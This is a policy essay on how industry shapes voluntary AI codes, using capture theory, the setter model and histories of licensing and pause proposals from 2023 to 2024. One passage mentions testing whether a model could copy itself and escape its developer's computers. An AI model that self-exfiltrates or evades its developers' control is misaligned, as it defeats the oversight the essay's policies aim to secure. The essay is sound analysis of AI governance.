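# How industry-shaped AI codes set the agenda, and which policy options they leave out

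## What agenda-setting power is, and what an AI rulebook could contain

An AI code of conduct is a published set of commitments about how companies will build, test and release AI models. Governments and international bodies have produced several since 2023, including the White House commitments and the G7 code of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the European Union's code of practice of 2025. Most are voluntary, and only some are backed by law. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The codes are similar. A company that signs agrees to test its own models, to decide for itself what level of risk will lead it to add safeguards or stop, and to publish some account of what it does. The codes rarely include liability for harm, government licences, outside approval, limits on computation or pauses in development.

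People who negotiate or criticise AI codes mostly argue about clauses, such as how many days a company has to report an incident, or whether it must assess a risk or only "aim to" do so. These arguments matter, but somebody could win all of them and still lose on the main question, which is who tests AI systems and who decides whether to release them. If everyone assumes from the start that companies will do both, even a well-drafted code can settle that question without anyone having raised it.

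Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which problems and policy options are seriously discussed, as distinct from the power to win a vote on them. The question of whether industry has had this power over AI codes combines two older ones, from economics about how industries come to influence their own regulation, and from political science about how issues stay off the agenda.

### Regulatory capture

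The economic literature starts from George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe it as discrediting the idea that regulation arises solely to correct market failures for the public's benefit. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reasoning, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that a compact group of producers can agree to share the cost of lobbying and campaign money far more easily than a scattered mass of consumers can. Politicians therefore face firms that are well informed and organised, and consumers who hardly know that a decision is coming.

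Readers came to call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Stigler also put the claim too strongly. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" as the first of the article's weaknesses. It is much more believable that organised producers tend to do well than that they always win.

In the classic version of the theory, the firms already in a market want *strict* rules, because a licence or an expensive standard keeps newcomers out. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours market solutions, applies this to AI through Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists want the liquor shops closed on Sunday for moral reasons, bootleggers want them closed because they sell liquor themselves, and together they get the law passed. R Street casts AI safety advocates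 as the sincere Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers, who can bear compliance costs that a smaller rival could not afford. It also argues that fear of AI risk becomes a rule of thumb for lawmakers, which narrows the options they consider and leads them to neglect private arrangements such as insurance and voluntary standards. So both those who want more regulation and those who want less claim that the options have been unfairly narrowed, but someone who had read only Stigler would look for capture in a proposal for licensing and not in the absence of one.

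*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of regulatory capture that covers both cases. Under this definition, capture occurs when industry influences policymakers through a particular mechanism, and that influence leads to a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest. The outcome could be a barrier to entry, as in Stigler, but it could also be a rule too weak to protect anyone, an agency without the money to enforce its rules, or no rule at all.

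Both parts have to hold, which rules out many cases. If officials leave licensing out of a code because they have concluded, without pressure from companies, that no agency could run it, that is not capture. This is true even if the companies are delighted and the officials turn out to be wrong. Nor is it capture when a company talks officials out of a rule that would have done more harm than good. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, since companies know things about their systems that regulators do not. They also decline to settle which AI policies go against the public interest, because the goals of AI regulation are in dispute. A missing option therefore cannot prove capture by itself. One also needs to argue that the public would have been better off with the option, and to show that industry is the reason it is missing.

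Agenda-setting is one of 15 mechanisms of influence on their list and came up most often, in 15 of their 17 interviews with policy experts. Their definition includes framing, which means describing a problem so that some solutions look natural and others look irrelevant. For example, if the problem with advanced AI is that nobody knows what a new model can do, better tests are the obvious remedy. But tests look irrelevant and liability looks like the obvious remedy if the problem is that the people who take the risks do not pay for the accidents. Both descriptions can be true at once. Framing is a common way to gain power over which options are considered, though a chair who decides whom to invite and what goes on the programme can have that power without changing anyone's view of the problem.

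### Power over what people get to decide

Political scientists came to the same subject through a dispute about method. In the 1950s and 1960s, Robert Dahl studied who governed New Haven, Connecticut, by examining actual decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each decision, he recorded who initiated the proposal that passed, who vetoed a proposal and whose proposal failed, then counted wins and losses. Different people won on different subjects, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Applying this method to an AI code would mean comparing the companies' comments on a draft with the final text and counting how many of their requests were adopted. The count would be informative, but it could show companies losing half their disputes without showing that liability had never come up.

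In 1960, E. E. Schattschneider wrote, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." According to *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* (2016), Schattschneider saw the conflict over which questions people will fight about as the deepest in politics. Any way of organising a decision favours some conflicts over others, which Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticise Dahl in 1962. They argued that power has two faces. The first is visible when A beats B in a decision. A exercises the second by using values, procedures or institutions to limit public debate to matters that are fairly harmless to A, so that B's more threatening demands never come up.

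Bachrach and Baratz's second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), called this nondecision-making and gave an example from a study of a small American town under the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that people without professional training held most of the leading posts, and that by tradition the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. Nobody had to vote them down, so a researcher who counted votes would have found no sign of the conflict. The tradition of unanimity suggests a parallel with voluntary codes, where an option has poor prospects even before anyone drafts it if one important company would refuse to accept it.

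Steven Lukes thought this view was still too narrow, because Bachrach and Baratz required a grievance that an observer could find, even if only in private. In *Power*, Lukes (1974) proposed a third view, in which A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants, so that no grievance arises and the arrangement seems natural or unchangeable. Lukes (2012) later included the power to frame issues, since a person who accepts a misleading description of a problem may support policies against their own interests.

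Lukes's best evidence is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had US Steel, which had built the city, and a strong party organisation. For years US Steel hardly had to do anything. People anticipated how it might react, and when activists approached its executives, they were sympathetic but would not commit either way. Crenson then compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. His explanation is close to Olson's, that the costs of clean air fall on a few firms while the benefits are spread thinly over everybody.

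#### How to study something that did not happen

The standard objection to this is a serious one. For every event, infinitely many other things failed to happen, and Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, asked which of them researchers should count. Researchers who pick the ones that seem important will find whatever they set out to find. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that the necessary data are hard or impossible to gather, that even the available data support no sensible conclusions about who has power, and that political science could do without the concept.

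Bachrach and Baratz conceded in 1963 that nobody can see a nondecision, but replied that a researcher can see a latent issue and the rules and habits that bear on it. Polsby gave a more useful answer in a passage that Lukes quotes, where he accepted that researchers can study one kind of non-event, an outcome that a significant number of people wanted and openly pursued but did not get. If a named person proposed licensing for AI models in a named forum on a known date, and a later text does not contain it, then an outside critic does not have to invent the missing option. A researcher can ask at what stage it dropped out, who was present, and what they said about it.

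The trail shows that an option disappeared. To show that power made it disappear, Lukes requires grounds for thinking that things would otherwise have gone differently, and a mechanism by which A prevented that. The Gary study has both, and uses neighboring East Chicago to show what a similar city did without a single dominant company. It also relies on an assumption that is unusually easy to accept, that people would rather not breathe poison (provided, as Lukes notes, that clean air does not mean losing their jobs). No similarly easy assumption is available for AI policy. Well-informed people with no stake in any AI company disagree about whether licensing would do more good than harm, so one cannot assume that a better-informed public would have demanded it.

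Lukes could not decide whether a company exercises power when its engineer explains to an official why a proposed rule would not work, and the official drops the rule for that reason. He answered both yes, because the company changed the outcome, and no, because the official freely accepted a reason. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the rule would have served the public. Tracing dropped proposals also misses ideas that people abandoned without voicing them, as the Springdale administrators did. If anything, the method understates power over the agenda, though researchers using it may also mistake sensible rejections for suppressed proposals.

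### The setter model: what the right to propose is worth

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, used a small mathematical model of local referendums to examine how much it matters who writes the proposal. A school superintendent or a highway department, whom they call the setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, the default applies, meaning the rules that hold if no new agreement is reached. The law fixes this default in advance.

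The setter in their model wants to spend more than the voters do. Voters will accept an inflated budget as long as it is better for them than the default, so a worse default lets the setter win approval for a larger budget. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The more dilapidated the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one voters will approve, although on ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, once a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' consent for any budget above an amount based on the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6 percent a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had a very low default, often zero, and the model predicts that, other things equal, they would later spend more than other districts.

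The same reasoning works for a setter who wants less than the public. In a simple example, the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest imaginable). The public's ideal is 50, and it likes a proposal less the further the proposal is from 50 in either direction. Industry's ideal is 20, and the default is 10. Industry writes the proposal, and the public (or a government acting faithfully for it) accepts or rejects it.

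The default of 10 is 40 points from the public's ideal of 50, so the public will accept any proposal from 10 to 90. (The range includes both endpoints because Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes.) Industry proposes its own ideal of 20, and the public accepts because it prefers 20 to 10. The outcome is 30 points from the public's ideal.

If the public's negotiators are very good at bargaining over clauses, they might win shorter deadlines and firmer verbs, moving the result from 20 to 22 or 23. If somebody could instead put a rival proposal of 50 to the vote, it would win, and the result would move by 30 points. The 30 points follow from the model, but the two or three points for wording are an assumption about how far a text can move once its type is settled. If negotiating clauses could move a code by 15 points, the menu of proposals would be correspondingly less important.

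The outcome also depends on the default. Suppose a fairly strict law, at 70, will take effect unless an agreement replaces it. The public is now only 20 points from the default, so it will accept only proposals between 30 and 70. Industry would still like 20, but the public would reject that, so industry has to give up 10 points and offer 30, even though it alone can make proposals.

| Default | What the public accepts | What industry offers and gets | Distance from the public's ideal |
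|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 to 90 | 20 | 30 |

For a default *d*, the result is either 20 or 50 − |*d* − 50|, whichever is larger. As the lower half of the table shows, a stricter default does not always help the public. From 80 upwards, the public dislikes the default so much that it will accept industry's favourite, as it did at 10. The default limits the setter only if the public prefers it to industry's favourite. On this model, campaigners who want a strong code should prefer a moderate background law to a draconian one.

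Under a voluntary code, unlike in a school referendum, the companies can refuse too. With the default at 10, industry is 10 points from its ideal and will sign nothing above 30. A government that took over the drafting but still needed the companies' signatures could therefore get 30 at most, and the rival proposal at 50 would succeed only as a binding law. With the default at 70, industry is 50 points from its ideal and would sign at 50. The outcome thus depends on control of the draft, the power to bind and the default, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole 30 points to the menu alone.

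Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that they model a single vote, with full turnout and no uncertainty, in which the setter knows what voters want and nobody forms coalitions or trades favours. Some of the model's other simplifications matter more for AI. Officials with their own aims, rather than voters, decide whether to accept an AI code. The model has one setter, but the AI industry consists of rival companies that sometimes want different rules. The model's setter cannot change the default, whereas AI companies can lobby over the laws that would apply without a code. A code may also weaken those laws through displacement, in which a voluntary code lowers the demand for binding rules. Finally, the model takes preferences as given, so it cannot account for Lukes's third kind of power.

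A monopoly on proposals also has advantages. Romer and Rosenthal note that it always produces a decision, and with little effort, while open competition between proposals can sometimes cycle without reaching one. This matters to governments that want some agreement this year.

The model's most misleading feature here is its single scale, because the policy options differ in kind. A code could require a great deal of disclosure but impose no liability, and it is not obvious where on the scale that code would belong. It therefore helps to consider the options separately.

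### Eight tools

The table compares eight tools for regulating AI models by who usually makes the decision, when it usually takes effect, and what usually happens when something goes wrong. A particular law may differ.

| Tool | Who decides | When it acts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run evaluation | The company designs the test and judges the result | During development and before release, sometimes after | The company chooses whether to fix, delay or release anyway |
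| Capability threshold | The company sets the level and judges whether a model has reached it | When a test shows that a model has reached the level | The company adds safeguards or stops, as it said it would; if it does not, it loses credibility |
| Disclosure | The company, or a law that prescribes the contents | Around release, at intervals, or after an incident | Public criticism; a fine, where a law requires the report |
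| Liability | A court, when an injured party sues | After harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit acts earlier | The company pays compensation |
| Licensing | A government agency | Before training or release, and for as long as the licence runs | The agency refuses or withdraws the permit, and the company may not go ahead |
| Independent approval | A body outside the company | Before release | The model stays unreleased |
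| Compute limit | A legislature, a regulator or the parties to a treaty | Before and during training | The company has to stop the training run or face a penalty |
| Pause | Governments, or companies acting together | From a set date, for all models above some level | Penalties under a binding pause; under a voluntary one, others may resume |

In *developer-run evaluation*, the company that built a model designs and runs the tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A typical test checks whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability or risk at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A threshold has no effect if the evaluation doesn't detect that the model has crossed it. *Disclosure* means publishing or reporting safety plans, test results or incidents. A law can make all of these binding, for instance by fining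 a company that files a false report, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate people harmed by a product or act. Because the company bears the cost of its mistakes, it has a reason to look for them itself, and no official has to predict which models are dangerous or write tests for them. But a court acts only after someone has suffered harm and can show what caused it, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds everything it owns.

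*Licensing* requires a company to get a government permit before it trains or releases certain models, and the government can refuse or withdraw the permit. *Independent approval* requires a company to get the consent of a body outside the company before it releases a model. The two overlap, since an agency that licenses each release is also approving it. But a licence can also cover training, and can apply to the company as a whole and not just to one model. The approving body need not be part of the government, as long as its refusal is binding.

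Approval is easy to confuse with an *independent audit*, an outside check that reports on a developer or a model but cannot by itself stop a release. Phrases like "independent external evaluation" could mean either. If the company is still allowed to release the model after a bad result, the check is an audit. An audit can still do much good, because the company is no longer the only one assessing its own work, and a published report may embarrass it into waiting. But the company still decides whether to release the model, so a code may contain plenty of auditing without any approval.

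Compute triggers and compute limits are also easy to confuse. "Compute" here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A *compute trigger* is an amount above which duties such as reporting apply. A *compute limit* is an amount that a developer may not exceed. If a company plans a training run of twice 10^26 operations, a trigger set at 10^26 would let it proceed as long as it met those duties, while a limit set at the same figure would force it to halve the run or cancel it.

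A *pause* is a halt to the development of models above some level, either for a fixed time or until conditions are met. If the level is set by compute, a pause may look the same as a compute limit while it lasts. But a limit can stand indefinitely and allows everything below it, while a pause is meant to end. A company that promises to stop at its own threshold has also promised a kind of pause, but one that applies only to itself and depends on how it interprets its own tests. When a pause lasts until conditions are met, whoever decides that they have been met holds most of the power.

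## Licensing in 2023: proposed in the Senate, absent from the White House and G7 codes

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Microsoft endorsed the idea the following week. In September the subcommittee's chair and its senior Republican put a licensing regime at the top of their outline for an AI law. Licensing therefore meets Polsby's test for studying something that did not happen, because named people openly asked for it on known dates. But it does not appear in the commitments the White House announced in July or in the code of conduct the G7 published in October.

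### What each proposal would have licensed

The official transcript of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows Altman becoming more specific under questioning. His opening statement suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements above some level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed that a model pass set tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and that independent experts, not just the company or the agency, audit whether it met the standards.

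Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the licensing threshold would be by the amount of training compute, but that he preferred to set it by abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. On that account, OpenAI could have kept selling its existing products without a license.

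Microsoft set out a more detailed scheme in its white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. A new regulator would issue licences to develop or deploy "highly capable" models. To get one, a company might have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and pass several checkpoints. Microsoft also wanted licences for the operators of data centres where companies test or run such models, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. The operators would check which developers they were serving, much as banks check their customers, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. AI that controls higher-risk infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, would run only in licensed facilities. The government would decide who got a licence,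 but Microsoft offered to help it define the threshold for needing one and the conditions attached.

The senators' framework came from Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. The framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would register these companies and could audit those that applied for a licence. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

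The framework uses both "register" and "license", but a register is usually open to anyone who fills in the form. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which supported the plan, read it as requiring a licence that a company would have to apply for and receive. Even on that reading, the oversight body would check that a company had a testing programme, but the framework did not clearly give it the final decision on each model's results. The framework therefore included licensing but not necessarily independent approval. It also named GPT-4, which was already on the market, so it would have applied to OpenAI immediately.

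### The July commitments and the October code

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where the commitments mention particular systems, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which leaves out the models already on sale. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, highlighted this limit in its commentary. The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct followed on 30 October, with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart in the G7 code.

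| Subject | White House item | G7 action | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for risks before release | 1 | 1 | Developer-run evaluation |
| Finding vulnerabilities and misuse after release | 4 | 2 | Developer-run evaluation |
| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 2 | 4 | Disclosure |
| Public reports on what a model can and cannot do | 6 | 3 | Disclosure |
| Risk-management policies, which the company discloses | none | 5 | Disclosure |
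| Watermarks or other marks on AI-generated content | 5 | 7 | Disclosure, in a loose sense |
| Security against theft and insider threats | 3 | 6 | None of the eight |
| Research on risks to society | 7 | 8 | None of the eight |
| Using AI on problems such as climate and health | 8 | 9 | None of the eight |
| International technical standards | none | 10 | None of the eight |
| Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | none | 11 | None of the eight |

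Of the 19 items, four involve developer-run evaluation and seven involve disclosure. The other eight are worthwhile but do not determine whether a model may be released or who pays if it causes harm. Neither list contains a capability threshold, liability, licensing, independent approval, a compute limit or a pause. The closest thing to a threshold is the instruction in the G7 code's preamble not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but each organisation decides for itself what counts as substantial.

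Both texts provide for outside testing. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) gives the first White House commitment as "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The G7 code calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". The company arranges the testing in both cases. Neither text gives anyone else the right to choose the tester, decide how much access the tester gets, or block the model's release after a bad result. The outside tester is therefore at most an auditor, in terms of the eight tools.

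In its May white paper, Microsoft promised the White House that experts "independent of the product teams" would red-team its high-risk systems before deployment, but those experts could still be Microsoft employees.

In its section on new laws, the white paper proposed making testing by internal and external experts a condition for getting a licence, so a regulator could have refused a company with poor test results. Two months later, the White House text included much the same testing clause but no licence requirement.

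A voluntary code cannot create a licence, because only a law can forbid a company to act without a permit, and the White House had no such law to apply. The absence of licensing from these two codes therefore proves little by itself. The absence of independent approval is harder to explain this way, because the seven companies could have promised not to release a model until an outside body had approved it. They could also have promised to support a licensing law, as OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing.

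The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time, and that meanwhile the commitments "may be used as a framework for future government action". If officials did build on the commitments, they would start from a list that omits most of the policy tools.

### The argument that licensing protects incumbents

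At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said it was odd to hear large companies plead for regulation. Stigler's theory offers one explanation, which is that established firms welcome a licence because it keeps newcomers out. The R Street Institute adds that large firms have already paid the fixed costs of organising politically, while the entrepreneurs who would lose most have not yet entered the market and so have little voice. It also suggests that competitive pressure gives AI companies a motive to favour a rule that would slow their challengers. By its account, the technical lead in AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

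The details of Microsoft's scheme strengthen the argument, particularly where open models are concerned. Microsoft wanted powerful models to run in licensed data centres for permitted uses, with monitoring after release. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. They then can't keep the model in a licensed data centre or monitor how people use it. The scheme would therefore have come close to banning open models above the threshold, which would have benefited companies that sell access to closed ones. Microsoft also owned data centres of the kind that would need a licence, although it stressed that other operators could build and license their own.

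Two speakers at the hearing raised this danger. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who supported a new agency, warned of regulation so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman also called it a peril to impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not, and he wanted the threshold set high enough to exempt start-ups, researchers and open-source projects.

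A high compute threshold is a good answer to the capture argument at first, but it may not last. As algorithms improve, it takes less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold that only a few companies can reach this year may cover a university laboratory in five years. By then, the laboratory's model would have the dangerous ability too. If that ability is helping people create new pathogens, a small developer needs checking as much as a large one. But the rule does protect incumbents if legislators choose abilities that are impressive rather than dangerous. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against a badly chosen threshold than against licensing itself.

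R Street's argument also doesn't explain why licensing failed, only why a company might want it. If the leading companies wanted a licence as a barrier to entry and could set the agenda in Washington, they would probably have got it. Perhaps they wanted it less than they claimed, disagreed among themselves, or had less influence than their critics think. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared weak rules more than rules that protect incumbents, and the failure of licensing fits the first fear better than the second.

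### What counts as a licensable model, and who could judge it

A licensing law would have been hard to write even without lobbying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote of the senators' framework that the government would need definitions before it could license anyone appropriately.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined what it would take to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug until the agency approves it. AI has no equally clear point at which to require approval. If the market includes every company that develops an AI system for internal use, then it includes Walmart. Many other companies buy a model and adjust it, so a law would also have to settle whether the seller or the buyer needs the licence.

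A compute threshold is a simple but crude way to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AI Now objected that this threshold excluded every system then in operation, since it was just above the largest, and that a model's risk depends heavily on where people use it. Microsoft itself called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last.

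IBM's alternative was to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. But Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so this approach also makes it hard to define what the rules cover.

A new regulator would also need qualified staff. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". At the same hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman replied, "I love my current job", and offered to send recommendations for other people. A regulator that got its threshold from Microsoft and its staff from OpenAI's list would hardly be independent, even if it were competent.

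Hawley said at the hearing that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and preferred to let people sue. Four months later, his framework with Blumenthal included both an oversight body and a right to sue, along with strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Those rules would not cover the body's budget. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with those companies over how it will use the money, and meets them far more often than the public.

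The law has also become less favourable to a new AI agency since 2023. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now concludes that Congress would have to explicitly give a new AI agency the power to interpret its own statute, and that even this might not protect the agency from the courts.

These are good reasons to distrust a quick licensing law, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with developers. Somebody still has to judge which models are dangerous, and although the companies have the staff to do it, they also have a financial interest in selling their models.

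### Why licensing faded in Washington

Congress never settled these details. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as proposed but not enacted when it collected the text in September 2024. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* cited a report that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were planning their own licensing bill. No licensing law followed, and the US government used export controls when it held back models in June 2026.

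The documented resistance from companies was modest and public. At the May hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, was asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology and answered, "I don't think so". She conceded that some AI tools might need a licence, and later agreed that one could imagine needing a specialised agency. Google's white paper of the same month, which Microsoft's blueprint quotes with approval, recommended that governments direct existing sectoral regulators to update their oversight. Industry was therefore divided from the beginning, and senators who opposed licensing could cite a large company that preferred another approach.

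Companies also had plenty of access to officials. About a year after the July commitments, TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business sat on a federal AI safety board, which had nobody from a smaller AI company. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the companies were "actually making the rules". The board seats are evidence of access, but nothing in these public statements and reports shows a company asking the White House or Congress to drop licensing.

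They do show a change in the companies' public message. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a plea not to let ill-considered regulation slow America down. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* gives the hearing's title as "Winning the AI Race". Altman had already raised the worry about China in 2023, as one of the perils of an agency, and so had Senator Lindsey Graham, who wanted licences. But by 2025 senators had made it the subject of the hearing, and it is not clear whether they took this framing from the companies or the companies took it from them.

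OpenAI's position has since become vaguer. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI wants an existing federal centre to become the government's main testing body, but does not address whether that body should be able to halt a release. For Microsoft's position, the paper still cites the 2023 blueprint.

Anything beyond this is inference. The simplest explanation is that licensing needed a statute and Congress passed none, which requires no corporate influence. A more suspicious explanation is that OpenAI and Microsoft could safely endorse licensing because they expected Congress to do nothing. OpenAI's later vagueness is equally consistent with that explanation and with a change of mind under competition. Marcus, often a critic of the industry, told the senators that Altman's fears about the technology seemed sincere.

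Company influence is most plausible in the July commitments, because the White House needed signatures. Two of the seven signatories had publicly endorsed licensing, but a promise to accept outside approval would have needed the consent of all seven, including Google, which favoured existing regulators. On the setter model, the least willing company would have set the limit. Nobody has documented the negotiation well enough to show that this happened. But as long as Congress did nothing, the White House could add only what the companies were willing to sign, so they could avoid licensing without having to defeat it in Congress.

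## Pauses and compute limits: from the 2023 open letter to the Seoul commitments

Two months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, proposed something more drastic. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee.

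The open letter asked for a narrower pause than many people believed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that most AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The letter also listed measures that should follow the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Most of the eight tools had therefore been publicly proposed by March 2023, before any government had drafted a code.

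Two of the letter's ideas came from OpenAI, which had said that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. The institute quoted this statement and replied, "We agree. That point is now." At that stage, OpenAI and its critics disagreed more about when to limit compute than about whether anyone should.

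The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The letter also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. It collected 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed it, then announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

### From a common halt to sixteen separate promises

The idea of a pause next appeared in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan published in September 2023 for adding safeguards as the company's models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures did not keep up with its models. The nonprofit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, was also promoting policies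 of this kind, so the design did not come only from industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months.

Governments took up the subject at the first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which largely matched the letter's account of the risks, but they did not call for a pause. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries. They also gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, to be met mainly through testing and evaluation.

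Four developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France and to halt in extreme cases.

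| Step | Who would stop | What would cause the halt | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All laboratories together | A common start date, for anything above GPT-4 | Outsiders verify the pause; governments impose it if companies refuse |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | Developers test for risks, with some government testing |
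| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each signatory separately | Risk above the company's own threshold that it cannot reduce | The company |

The standard of proof also loosened. The institute wanted developers to follow protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Under the Seoul commitments, a company must still find that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold before it goes ahead. But the company makes that finding itself, and the commitments don't specify how certain it must be.

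### Who decides under the Seoul text

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which opens with the same subjects as all eight White House commitments of 2023, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. The thresholds and the promise to halt are new.

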